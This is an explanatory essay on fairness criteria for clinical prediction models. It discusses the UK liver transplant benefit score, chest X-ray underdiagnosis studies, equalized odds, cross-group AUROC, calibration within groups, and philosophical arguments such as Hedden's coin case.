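The five-year limit can change who gets a liver. A woman of 30 who would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one gains 37 years. A man of 65 who would live one year without a transplant and 15 with one gains 14. But within the five-year limit she gains two years and he gains four, so he gets the liver.

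A patient group objected to this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The designers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues add that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first integral is nearly the same for everyone. In practice the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although it was introduced to take benefit into account as well.

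### A model in which cancer prolonged life

Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, described a different fault. Predicted survival without a transplant was longer for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and for about three years patients with cancer rarely received livers under the score.

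This probably happened because the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different people. Patients listed for cancer often have livers that work fairly well. The reference patient in the cancer model had a bilirubin level (a sign of liver failure) of 22, compared with 62 in the other model. So some cancer patients can safely wait, as defenders of the scheme say, but that doesn't justify a model that predicts the same person would live longer if they developed a tumour.

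NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) tested 14 versions of the score on 1,194 registrations from the scheme's first year. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, and the paper rejected versions that put them first for less than 10% or more than 21% of donors. These limits loosely apply demographic parity by diagnosis, which makes sense as a check here because nobody trusted the survival predictions.

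The columns on transplants below compare what happened that year with a simulation of the version that the paper recommended.

| Patients | Registered | Got a transplant | Would get one in the simulation | Died or became too ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 788 | 46% | 47% | 6% |
| Women | 406 | 48% | 47% | 4% |
| Aged 17 to 49 | 376 | 41% | 35% | 3% |
| Aged 50 to 59 | 409 | 45% | 41% | 5% |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 379 | 55% | 63% | 7% |
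| With cancer | 256 | 26% | 32% | 7% |
| Without cancer | 938 | 53% | 51% | 5% |

(The age rows combine some of the paper's groups and omit 30 patients who were younger or older.)

The recommended version narrowed the gap by diagnosis but widened it by age, because cancer patients tend to be older. The paper acknowledged and accepted this. It used each group's share of the list as a benchmark for cancer but not for age. In simulations, the change also reduced patients' estimated years of life from 4,086 under the old score to 3,886 under the recommended one, while the number of deaths was almost the same (49 and 48). NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022.

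### Whether the score is unfair to the young

The five researchers who wrote the letter on cancer published a modelling study of age with four others in 2024. They started with 2,093 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough for the transplant list, and the researchers supplemented these records with synthetic data. Patients aged 25 to 49 were exactly as ill as those aged 60 or over by the standard measures of severity, but the median predictions for the two groups were very different.

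| Median, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant (out of about 1,826) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer even with a severity score below 49, the usual British minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a severity score above 60. The American and continental European systems in the study's comparison did not favour older patients in this way.

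Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Older people with the same blood results may well die sooner, and if so, they need the liver more urgently. But most patients get a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so NHS Blood and Transplant had few recorded deaths from later years and considered its estimates for that period potentially unreliable. The median younger patient's predicted survival of 861 days extends well into that period, so an error there would matter much more for them than for an older patient with a prediction of 263 days.

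The *Financial Times* made the issue widely known in November 2023 with the story of a 31-year-old woman who found that nobody could override her score and that she had no right of appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. This claim seems too strong, since the simulated update still gave livers to 78 of 205 patients aged 17 to 39, although they had a worse chance than people in their sixties.

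Waiting times appear to have followed the same pattern. The modelling study describes a shift of livers from younger to older patients after 2018. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a patient charity's response to an official review of the scheme, reports longer waits among people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties. According to the charity, the review linked these waits to the weight the score gives to age. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by several charities, a patient who received a liver at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year.

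### The defence that fewer people died

The people who designed and ran the scheme defend it by its results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. The charities also accept that fewer people died waiting. Even the modelling study found that death rates evened out across ages, a kind of equality the old system had not achieved. A patient of 65 could reasonably care more about equal death rates than about equal waiting times.

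The improvement has not been steady, though. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic and changes in the supply of livers also affect these figures, so they don't prove that the score caused the good years or stopped working in the worse ones. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from sharing livers nationally.

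The scheme came close to demographic parity by sex, made a patient's home region less important and brought death rates at different ages closer together. But it broke demographic parity by diagnosis and by age. It also broke conditional demographic parity by age, which allows selection rates to differ only because of severity of illness. This failure is more serious because it concerns patients who were equally ill by the usual measures.

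NHS Blood and Transplant deliberately uses something close to demographic parity in one part of the scheme. Some patients have a condition, such as unbearable itching, that ruins their lives without putting them at high risk of an early death. Because the score can't measure their need, a computer sets aside about 10% of the livers at random for these patients, who make up about 8% of adult non-emergency registrations. This is a sensible use of equal rates, although one such patient told the charities that being in this group "inevitably meant a longer wait".

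### What patients of different ages owe each other

Removing the five-year limit would not make the scheme neutral between ages. If the score counted all the years a patient stood to gain, the woman of 30 would score 37 and the man of 65 would score 14, and most people her age would rank above most people his age. Some would welcome this because he has already had the years she is asking for. Others would say that he has as much right to go on living as she has.

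The limit can be defended on principle, although nobody chose it for that reason. Counting only the next five years gives no one extra weight for having a longer life ahead. On this view, livers go to the patients in most danger, and older patients get more of them because they are in more danger. The argument depends on the predictions of survival without a transplant, which are the least reliable part of the score. It also leaves out what a young adult loses while waiting, such as a career or the chance to start a family.

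Narayanan and colleagues suggest using better data, constraining the ages of the patients selected, or leaving age out of the model, which they like least. The constraint, roughly demographic parity by age, would protect young patients from a bad prediction, but it would fix their share of those selected in advance, even if better data showed that older patients were in greater danger. It would be better to correct the survival estimates first, then compare selection rates among equally ill patients.

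The official review went further and proposed replacing the score. According to PSC Support, the draft of September 2025 recommended a simpler score based on need, including quality of life, without age as an "unadjusted variable". It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for people to calculate their own priority. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the critics who wrote the letter on cancer and the study of age. The new score does not appear to have been in use by early December 2026, and PSC Support complained that some earlier changes had waited more than five years.

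Britain has moved faster to change how it allocates donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. The old rules put children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older. From the second week of December 2026, children will come first for suitable adult hearts, and NHS Blood and Transplant expects child heart transplants to rise by a third. It was persuaded by the comparison between urgently ill children and urgently ill adults, which is conditional parity applied to waiting times. Some of the gap would have existed under any rule, because small children need small hearts and few children become donors. The new rule does not increase the supply of hearts, so some adults will now wait longer.

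## Equal error rates and equal accuracy

Demographic parity counts every patient in a group, ill or well. Equal opportunity counts only the patients who have the outcome, and requires a model to flag the same share of them in each group:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = b).$$

In other words, sensitivity must be equal. Equalized odds adds the same condition for patients without the outcome ($Y = 0$), so the false positive rate must be equal too. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both definitions, with lending as a main example. $Y = 1$ meant that a person would repay a loan, and equal opportunity required that people who would repay have the same chance of getting one in every group. In medicine, equal opportunity makes most sense when a flag leads to help that ill patients want.

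A perfect model satisfies both definitions, whatever the base rates.

A model can have equal error rates at one threshold and unequal ones at another. A stricter version of equalized odds therefore applies to the score $S$ itself:

$$P(S > t \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(S > t \mid Y = y, A = b) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1 \text{ and every } t.$$

The groups then have identical ROC curves, which plot a score's sensitivity against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. A looser version requires only that the groups have the same average score among ill patients and the same average score among healthy patients. In the two-group example, ill patients average 40% in Group A and 50% in Group B, and healthy patients average 15% and 21%, so the model fails even this version.

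### Adjusting the threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues also show how to make an existing model comply without retraining it. For equal opportunity, the hospital picks a target sensitivity and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match. Separate thresholds can achieve that only where the groups' ROC curves meet, which may be only at the endpoints, where the model is useless because it flags nobody or everybody.

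The solution is to randomize. The hospital sets two thresholds for a group, flags everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and tosses a weighted coin for each patient in between. Changing the weight produces any combination of true and false positive rates on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the ROC curve. The hospital then picks the best combination that every group can reach, given how much harm each kind of error does. At any false positive rate, the group with the lowest achievable sensitivity limits the sensitivity for every group.

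The model in the example has only two scores, so even equal opportunity requires some randomizing.

| Group A / Group B | Original model | A raised to 80% sensitivity | B lowered to 60% sensitivity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 60% / 60% | 64% / 64% |
| False positive rate | 10% / 23% | 55% / 23% | 10% / 17% | 18% / 18% |
| Ill patients missed | 80 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 80 / 120 | 73 / 109 |
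| False alarms | 80 / 160 | 440 / 160 | 80 / 120 | 145 / 127 |

Raising Group A's sensitivity to 80% means flagging 400 of its 800 low-risk patients at random. This finds 40 more ill people but causes 360 more false alarms. Lowering Group B's sensitivity to 60% means not flagging a quarter of its high-risk patients. The model then misses 60 more ill people and raises 40 fewer false alarms in Group B, and nothing changes for Group A.

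To satisfy equalized odds, the hospital flags one in eleven of the low-risk patients in group A and leaves about a fifth of the high-risk patients in group B unflagged. Across both groups, it misses 42 more ill people and raises 33 more false alarms than with the original model.

Group thresholds also have practical problems. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that these thresholds are hard to estimate for small groups, that their number multiplies with each added attribute, and that people do not always describe their race consistently.

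A model can also score better on a fairness measure without being useful. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* (Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues, 2024) used records of 16,481 patients to predict who would die within five years of having their bladder removed. It measured fairness with an equalized odds ratio, which is 1 when all groups have the same error rates. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.75, but it also raised the false positive rate from 83% to 89% and lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 74.2%. About 75% of the patients died, so predicting death for everyone would have been slightly more accurate than the adjusted model and would have had a perfect ratio of 1. Removing the correlation between the other inputs and the patient's race and sex before training also raised the ratio to 0.75, and it left accuracy almost unchanged.

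### Why a sick patient's chances should not depend on group

The moral argument for equal opportunity is that sick people have a claim to be identified and treated, and that their group should not weaken that claim. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, connect this idea to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. In their version, people with similar clinical need should have a similar chance of getting priority.

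The argument is strongest where doctors have a record of missing a disease in one group. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, the study of tools for a rare heart disease, prioritized equal opportunity over other criteria because doctors often miss this disease in Black Americans. In the study, 19% of Black patients had the disease, compared with 3% to 5% of patients in other groups, yet the three tools that worked at all met the equal opportunity criterion for Black patients. Unequal base rates therefore don't rule out equal sensitivity. But the study allowed a 20% difference in the rate of missed cases, and only 59 Black patients had the disease, so a few patients could have changed the result.

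### The objection from how risk is spread

A group's error rates depend on how risk is spread within the group as well as on how the model treats patients. Suppose 1,000 more people from Group A join the clinic, all with a risk of 10%. The model correctly scores them at 10% and flags none of them, and 100 turn out to be ill. Group A's sensitivity drops from 60% to 40%. By the standard of equal opportunity, the model is now much less fair to Group A, even though it treats every earlier patient as before and gives patients with the same risk the same decision.

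Hardt and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves, using two lending scenarios. In the first, wealth alone determines whether people repay a loan, and the lender scores everyone by wealth. If one group is poorer, the error rates differ, and equalizing them requires what the paper calls "corrective discrimination". In the second, the lender has a measure of financial behaviour that satisfies equalized odds, but makes its score more accurate by adding the applicant's group. Outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so comparing error rates cannot distinguish them, even though most people would call only the second lender's score profiling.

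They defend the criterion because it shifts the burden of uncertainty to the decision maker. A lender that predicts well for one group cannot benefit fully until it predicts well for the other, so it has a reason to collect better data. This argument works for a bank because the bank loses money on its own bad loans. In a hospital, patients bear much of the harm, including the 42 additional missed cases in the example, until somebody develops a better test.

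The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a more modest case in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that whether a score means the same thing in each group bears on what people should believe about a patient, while fairness usually concerns what they do. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a decision balances the harms of the two errors. In the example, the model produces one false positive for each false negative in Group A and 2.7 in Group B. Hellman considers such a difference a reason to suspect unfairness, but not unfair in itself.

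The ratio also depends on the spread of risk, which depends in turn on the tests the hospital uses. Group A's 80 missed patients look low-risk only on those tests. If researchers developed the tests on people like Group B, that choice helped to produce the gap, and a better test for Group A would narrow it without any coin tosses.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

The best-known medical evidence on unequal error rates comes from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who trained neural networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston, another at Stanford and the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One label the networks learned to predict was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is a missed disease, so the usual meanings of the two error rates are reversed. The researchers used a single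 threshold for everyone and compared the share of missed patients across groups.

In the Boston data, the network missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. In the Stanford data, it missed disease most often in women and patients aged 20 to 40. In the NIH data, it missed disease more often in men and people over 80, but that hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the test data contained few images from the oldest patients.

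Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that only selective underdiagnosis can explain this, since random noise would increase both errors. But the perfectly calibrated model in the example produces the same pattern, with more missed patients in Group A and more false alarms in Group B. Using one threshold for both groups can produce this pattern whenever risk is generally lower in one of them. This explanation also fits the study's own figures, in which women and younger patients with a "no finding" result were less likely to be ill than men and older patients with the same result.

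Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) make a similar objection in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. At Stanford, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40, depending on race. They argue that a single threshold should produce unequal error rates when differences are this large. Resampling the data or adjusting the thresholds could correct that.

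They also question the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. When researchers checked the software against radiologists at Stanford, its F1 score for "no finding", which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was as low as 0.76 out of 1. If radiologists themselves miss disease in some group, only new labels could fix the problem. With the existing labels, a network that copied their errors would look fair, like the earlier model trained on incomplete diagnoses, and one that detected the missed disease would seem to raise false alarms.

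Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already answered part of the objection by arguing that a group whose disease the network misses more often is worse off, even if lower prevalence is the reason. That is true, but the right remedy depends on the reason. Their results show that the networks missed recorded disease more often in certain groups, but not how much of the gap comes from the threshold, the labels or the networks themselves.

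Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 Stanford images that radiologists had labelled directly, it detected disease about as well as, or better than, three other radiologists, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. This makes faulty software labels a less likely explanation for these gaps, though the sample is small.

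In Spanish data, the same model had a gap of more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of 48 findings. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. The largest gap, 100 points for detecting a tracheostomy tube, probably reflects how few young adults had one.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found better performance for men than for women in all three of its datasets. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples the test data to represent groups equally and control prevalence, so that differences in prevalence are not mistaken for differences in the model's behaviour. Resampling addresses one of Bernhardt and colleagues' objections, but it cannot correct wrong labels.

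### Equal error rates in a new hospital

A model with equal error rates across groups at one hospital may have unequal ones at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In Boston, the error rates of ordinary models differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several training methods that discourage such gaps, or remove demographic information from the network, reduced the differences with little loss of AUROC.

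A model's accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly positively correlated. In a separate test, a model trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in women and men there. In Boston, its rate of missed disease was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than at Stanford.

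A developer who cannot test a model elsewhere might do better to choose the one whose internal features contain the least information about patients' age, race and sex. On average across 42 comparisons, this led to smaller gaps in error rates between groups at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Because this is only an average, a hospital that buys a model should still measure error rates on its own patients.

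### A model for switching antibiotics

Models that use ordinary hospital records raise the same questions. *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two models that predict each day whether an intensive-care patient could switch from an antibiotic drip to tablets. An early switch is more comfortable and avoids infections from the drip. On MIMIC data, the model with 5 features had an AUROC of 0.78, and the model with 37 features had an AUROC of 0.80.

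Both models satisfied the researchers' test of equalized odds for most groups. The smaller model failed for patients aged about 90, Native American patients and patients on Medicaid. The larger model failed only for patients aged about 30, for whom its sensitivity was 64%, compared with 85% overall. Adjusting thresholds fixed every failure except the one for Native American patients. They accounted for only about 12 of the 4,347 stays in the test data, too few to show reliably whether the model passes or fails for that group.

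The label is also imperfect because it records when doctors made the switch, which may be after the patient was ready. Some apparent false positives may therefore be correct.

### Equal AUROC and what it leaves out

Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by comparing AUROCs between groups, as the MIMIC-IV audit did. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) warns against relying on ranking measures such as AUROC for rare X-ray findings, where a model may still miss many cases at the threshold doctors use.

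Equality of AUROC has another weakness, which is that it compares a group's ill patients only with healthy patients from the same group. Halving every score in Group B would therefore leave both groups' AUROCs unchanged. A cross-group version draws the two patients from different groups:

$$\text{xAUC}_{a,b} = P(S_i > S_j \mid Y_i = 1,\, Y_j = 0,\, A_i = a,\, A_j = b).$$

For the original model in the example, with ties counting half, the four possible comparisons are:

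| | Healthy patient from A | Healthy patient from B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patient from A | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ill patient from B | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The ordinary AUROCs, 0.75 and 0.79, are close. But if a clinic treats patients in order of predicted risk, an ill patient from A is much less likely to rank above a healthy patient from B than an ill patient from B is to rank above a healthy patient from A.

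Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues extend this idea to the concordance index, which is the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event sooner also has the higher score. They trained a stroke model on data from three long-running American studies. Its concordance was similar among Black participants (0.72) and white participants (0.75). But in pairs of one Black and one white participant, the model ranked the two correctly 83% of the time when the Black participant had a stroke first and only 62% of the time when the white participant did.

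The perfectly calibrated model in the example has this gap too, so the gap doesn't prove that the stroke model is faulty. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model, that raising one group's scores improves the ranking in one direction and worsens it in the other. In their analysis of deaths among 7,874 older people in Minnesota, a model that included sex correctly ranked 80% of the pairs in which a man died before a woman, and 43% of those in which the woman died first. Without sex, the figures were 64% and 63%. Concordance within each sex hardly changed, so the usual comparison would not have shown the difference.

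The number of these comparisons grows quickly, from four for two groups to 25 for five. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore propose one figure per group in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. It covers every pair of patients in which at least one belongs to that group. They tested it by applying the PREVENT heart-risk equations to 166,088 patients. The ordinary AUROC was 0.78 for both Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, but the group-level AUROC was 0.71 for Hispanic patients and 0.79 for non-Hispanic patients.

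The concordance version of the new measure is 0.84 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for the others, which gives the opposite impression. For patients with public insurance, the group-level AUROC is 0.83 and the group-level concordance is 0.63. Both versions use the same patients and equations, so a hospital's conclusion could depend on which version it chooses.

Combining the comparisons can also hide the difference that the cross-group measures reveal. In the two-group example, the group-level AUROC is 0.78 for A and 0.79 for B, because each figure includes both the 0.69 and the 0.85. With only a few groups, reporting every comparison separately is better.

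## Calibration within each group

Equal error rates start from patients' outcomes. Calibration within groups starts from the score and requires it to match the actual risk in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and every group } a.$$

A weaker condition, sufficiency, requires only that a given score go with the same risk in each group, even if the number itself is off:

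$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b).$$

Calibration within each group is also called sufficiency, after the term "sufficient statistic". Elzayn and Goldin (2026) explain in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that once a doctor has a score calibrated this way, learning the patient's group gives no further information about the outcome.

Predictive parity ignores the individual scores and looks only at flagged patients:

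$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=b).$$

The two-group example satisfies all three conditions only because its model has two scores and flags patients who receive one of them. Each row below is a different invented case with 200 flagged patients per group.

| Group A | Group B | Calibration within groups | Sufficiency | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at 30%, 120 ill | 200 at 30%, 120 ill | No | Yes | Yes |
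| 100 at 80%, 80 ill; 100 at 40%, 40 ill | 50 at 80%, 40 ill; 150 at 40%, 60 ill | Yes | Yes | No (60% and 50%) |
| 100 at 80%, 80 ill; 100 at 40%, 40 ill | 100 at 80%, 60 ill; 100 at 40%, 60 ill | No | No | Yes (60% in both) |

In the top row, every score is half what it should be, so the developer can fix the scores by doubling them all, without knowing anyone's group. In the middle row, the scores are right, and predictive parity fails because more of Group B's flagged patients are borderline. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that a calibrated score with more than two values will generally not give equal predictive values across groups. In the bottom row, the flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a doctor who told a Group B patient that her risk was either 80% or 40% would be wrong in both cases. The developer would have to correct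 Group B's scores separately.

### What a shared threshold does

Calibration matters to clinicians mainly because they decide whether to treat by comparing a patient's risk with a threshold. Suppose a treatment is worth giving above a risk of 10%, meaning its benefit to an ill patient is nine times its harm to a healthy one. Suppose also that the score is accurate in Group A but is half the true risk in Group B.

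| True risk | Score in A | Decision in A | Score in B | Decision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | No treatment | 4% | No treatment |
| 12% | 12% | Treatment | 6% | No treatment |
| 18% | 18% | Treatment | 9% | No treatment |
| 24% | 24% | Treatment | 12% | Treatment |

The hospital officially uses one threshold, but it treats patients in Group B only when their true risk is at least 20%. That threshold would be right if treatment did four times as much good as harm, but here it does nine times as much. In effect, the hospital gives less than half as much weight to illness in Group B.

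If 1,000 people in Group B have true risks between 10% and 20%, averaging 15%, then 150 of them are or will be ill. Treating all 1,000 would bring 1,350 units of good (150 × 9) and 850 units of harm, so the group loses 500 units of net benefit if these people go untreated. A score that overstated the group's risk would instead lead clinicians to treat people who would be better off untreated.

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that calibration is a matter of fairness mainly because miscalibration reliably leads to unjustifiable differences in treatment. A hospital that knew about the error could correct for it by using a 5% threshold for Group B, but patients would still hear the wrong risk estimate, which many use to make their own decisions.

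The COMPAS score is miscalibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who applied one cut-off to everyone would detain women at a lower risk of reoffending than men.

### Fifty men and fifty women

A score can be calibrated across all patients but badly miscalibrated within each sex. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example with 100 patients and a threshold of 50%.

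| Patients | Score | True risk | Ill | Healthy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 men | 80% | 40% | 4 | 6 | Treatment |
| 40 women | 80% | 90% | 36 | 4 | Treatment |
| 40 men | 20% | 10% | 4 | 36 | No treatment |
| 10 women | 20% | 60% | 6 | 4 | No treatment |

The model is calibrated overall, because 40 of the 50 patients with a score of 80% are ill, and 10 of the 50 with a score of 20% are ill. But at either score, a woman's true risk is 50 percentage points higher than a man's.

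At a threshold of 50%, treating an ill patient does as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. The hospital treats the ten men with a score of 80%, which helps four of them and harms six. It does not treat the ten women with a score of 20%, although treatment would help six of them and harm four. If each patient helped or harmed counts as one unit, men would be better off by two units if the hospital treated none of them, and women would be better off by two units if it treated them all.

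Over all 100 patients, the model still looks good because using it helps 40 people and harms 10, a net gain of 30, while treating everyone or no one would gain nothing. But a hospital that ignored the model and treated every woman and no men would do better, helping 42 and harming 8, a net gain of 34.

Calibration within each sex would have prevented this. Hoessly writes net benefit in a form that, applied to a single group $a$, becomes

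$$NB_a = \frac{f_a}{1-t}\,(PPV_a - t),$$

where $f_a$ is the share of the group that the model flags, $PPV_a$ is its positive predictive value and $t$ is the threshold. If the score is calibrated in the group, every flagged patient belongs to a set whose real risk is at least $t$. The average risk among flagged patients is then at least $t$ too, and the net benefit cannot be negative. The same reasoning shows that leaving the unflagged patients untreated does no harm on average.

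This guarantee is useful but modest. Using the model is no worse for the group than treating all of its members or none, but the model can still help one group far more than another. Calibration is also stricter than the guarantee requires. If scores of 80% and 20% corresponded to actual risks of 90% and 10% for everyone, decisions at a threshold of 50% would be just as good.

### The argument from coins

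The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a stronger claim for calibration. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for an algorithm to be fair. Unfairness here means unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to. The argument has three premises:

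1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate all ten of the other criteria at once, even when the groups have equal base rates.

In the coin case, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms at random. The algorithm reports that chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It does not use the room assignment, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

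| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in Room B because the borderline coins are there. A good diagnostic model would likewise make more mistakes at a clinic that saw mostly doubtful cases than at one that saw mostly clear ones. The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but it must satisfy calibration within groups because each score is the coin's actual chance.

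Hedden gives a separate argument that fairness requires calibration, since passing one test does not make it a requirement. If a score of 80% corresponded to different risks in two groups, it would be different evidence in each, and relying on it would seem to treat people differently because of their group. Hedden adds that fairness may require only sufficiency, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group, and that the reason for wanting the score to match that risk may be accuracy.

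Calibration within each group can conflict with leaving the group out of the model. If the coins had no labels, but every coin in Room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in Room B had a 30% chance, only a score that used the room could be calibrated within each room. Hedden would be inclined to use the room. People who want to include race in clinical models make the same choice.

### Replies to the argument

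In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) dispute how widely the second premise applies. Anyone could check a coin's label by tossing that coin many times, but a patient's risk of dying of cancer within ten years has to be estimated from other people's records, because the patient lives those years only once. They argue that judging people by data about others needs a moral justification that reading a coin's label does not. Such predictions might therefore have to meet further requirements to be fair, perhaps including equal error rates.

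This limits Hedden's conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite, because it shows only that equal error rates *might* be necessary for predictions about patients. Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which real people are sent to two rooms at random. The model can be any calibrated model of those people, including one built on other people's records. Its error rates may differ between the rooms, but it has not been unfair to anyone because of their room.

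Hedden accepts that race and sex, unlike the rooms, shape people's lives, and so the features a model uses, and that they have been grounds for oppression. Chance would also seldom make two rooms of several thousand people as different as the two rooms of 20 in the table, so a large gap in error rates between real groups must have some other cause. Hedden allows that such a gap can be evidence of unfairness, which gives a hospital reason to look for the cause before changing any thresholds.

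Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the argument for calibration. Everybody belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and the definition of calibration doesn't determine which of these figures is Emily's risk.

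Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect model could be calibrated in every possible group, because for any other model one can define a group as the people it got wrong. (Calibrating over many overlapping groups reduces the problem but does not remove it.)

Hu is right that calibration by race does not make a score mean the same thing for any two individuals. But the argument about thresholds depends only on the average risk within each group. If women with a score of 80% have an actual risk of 67.5%, clinicians who use a shared threshold will treat women too readily. Correcting the error helps women on average, whatever any individual woman's risk is.

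*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares algorithms with ordinary hiring, where people don't consider a lack of calibration enough to make a decision unfairly biased, and argues that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. The comparison is weaker for medicine because patients may use a predicted risk to make decisions about their own care, while job applicants are rarely given such a number.

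### Calibrated but useless, and calibrated to a bad record

In the two-group example, suppose the developer drops the blood test that separates ill from healthy patients in Group A and keeps the one that works in Group B. The model can now do no better for Group A than give all 1,000 patients a score of 20%. Since 200 of them are ill, the model is still perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 50%, however, it flags nobody in Group A and misses the 120 ill patients it used to find. At a threshold of 15%, it flags everyone, which raises the number of false alarms from 80 to 800. The group's AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

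*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) describes a calibrated predictor that does not distinguish among the members of one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, in which banks judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their income and credit history. Banks could use calibrated scores and still deny loans to reliable borrowers in poor areas.

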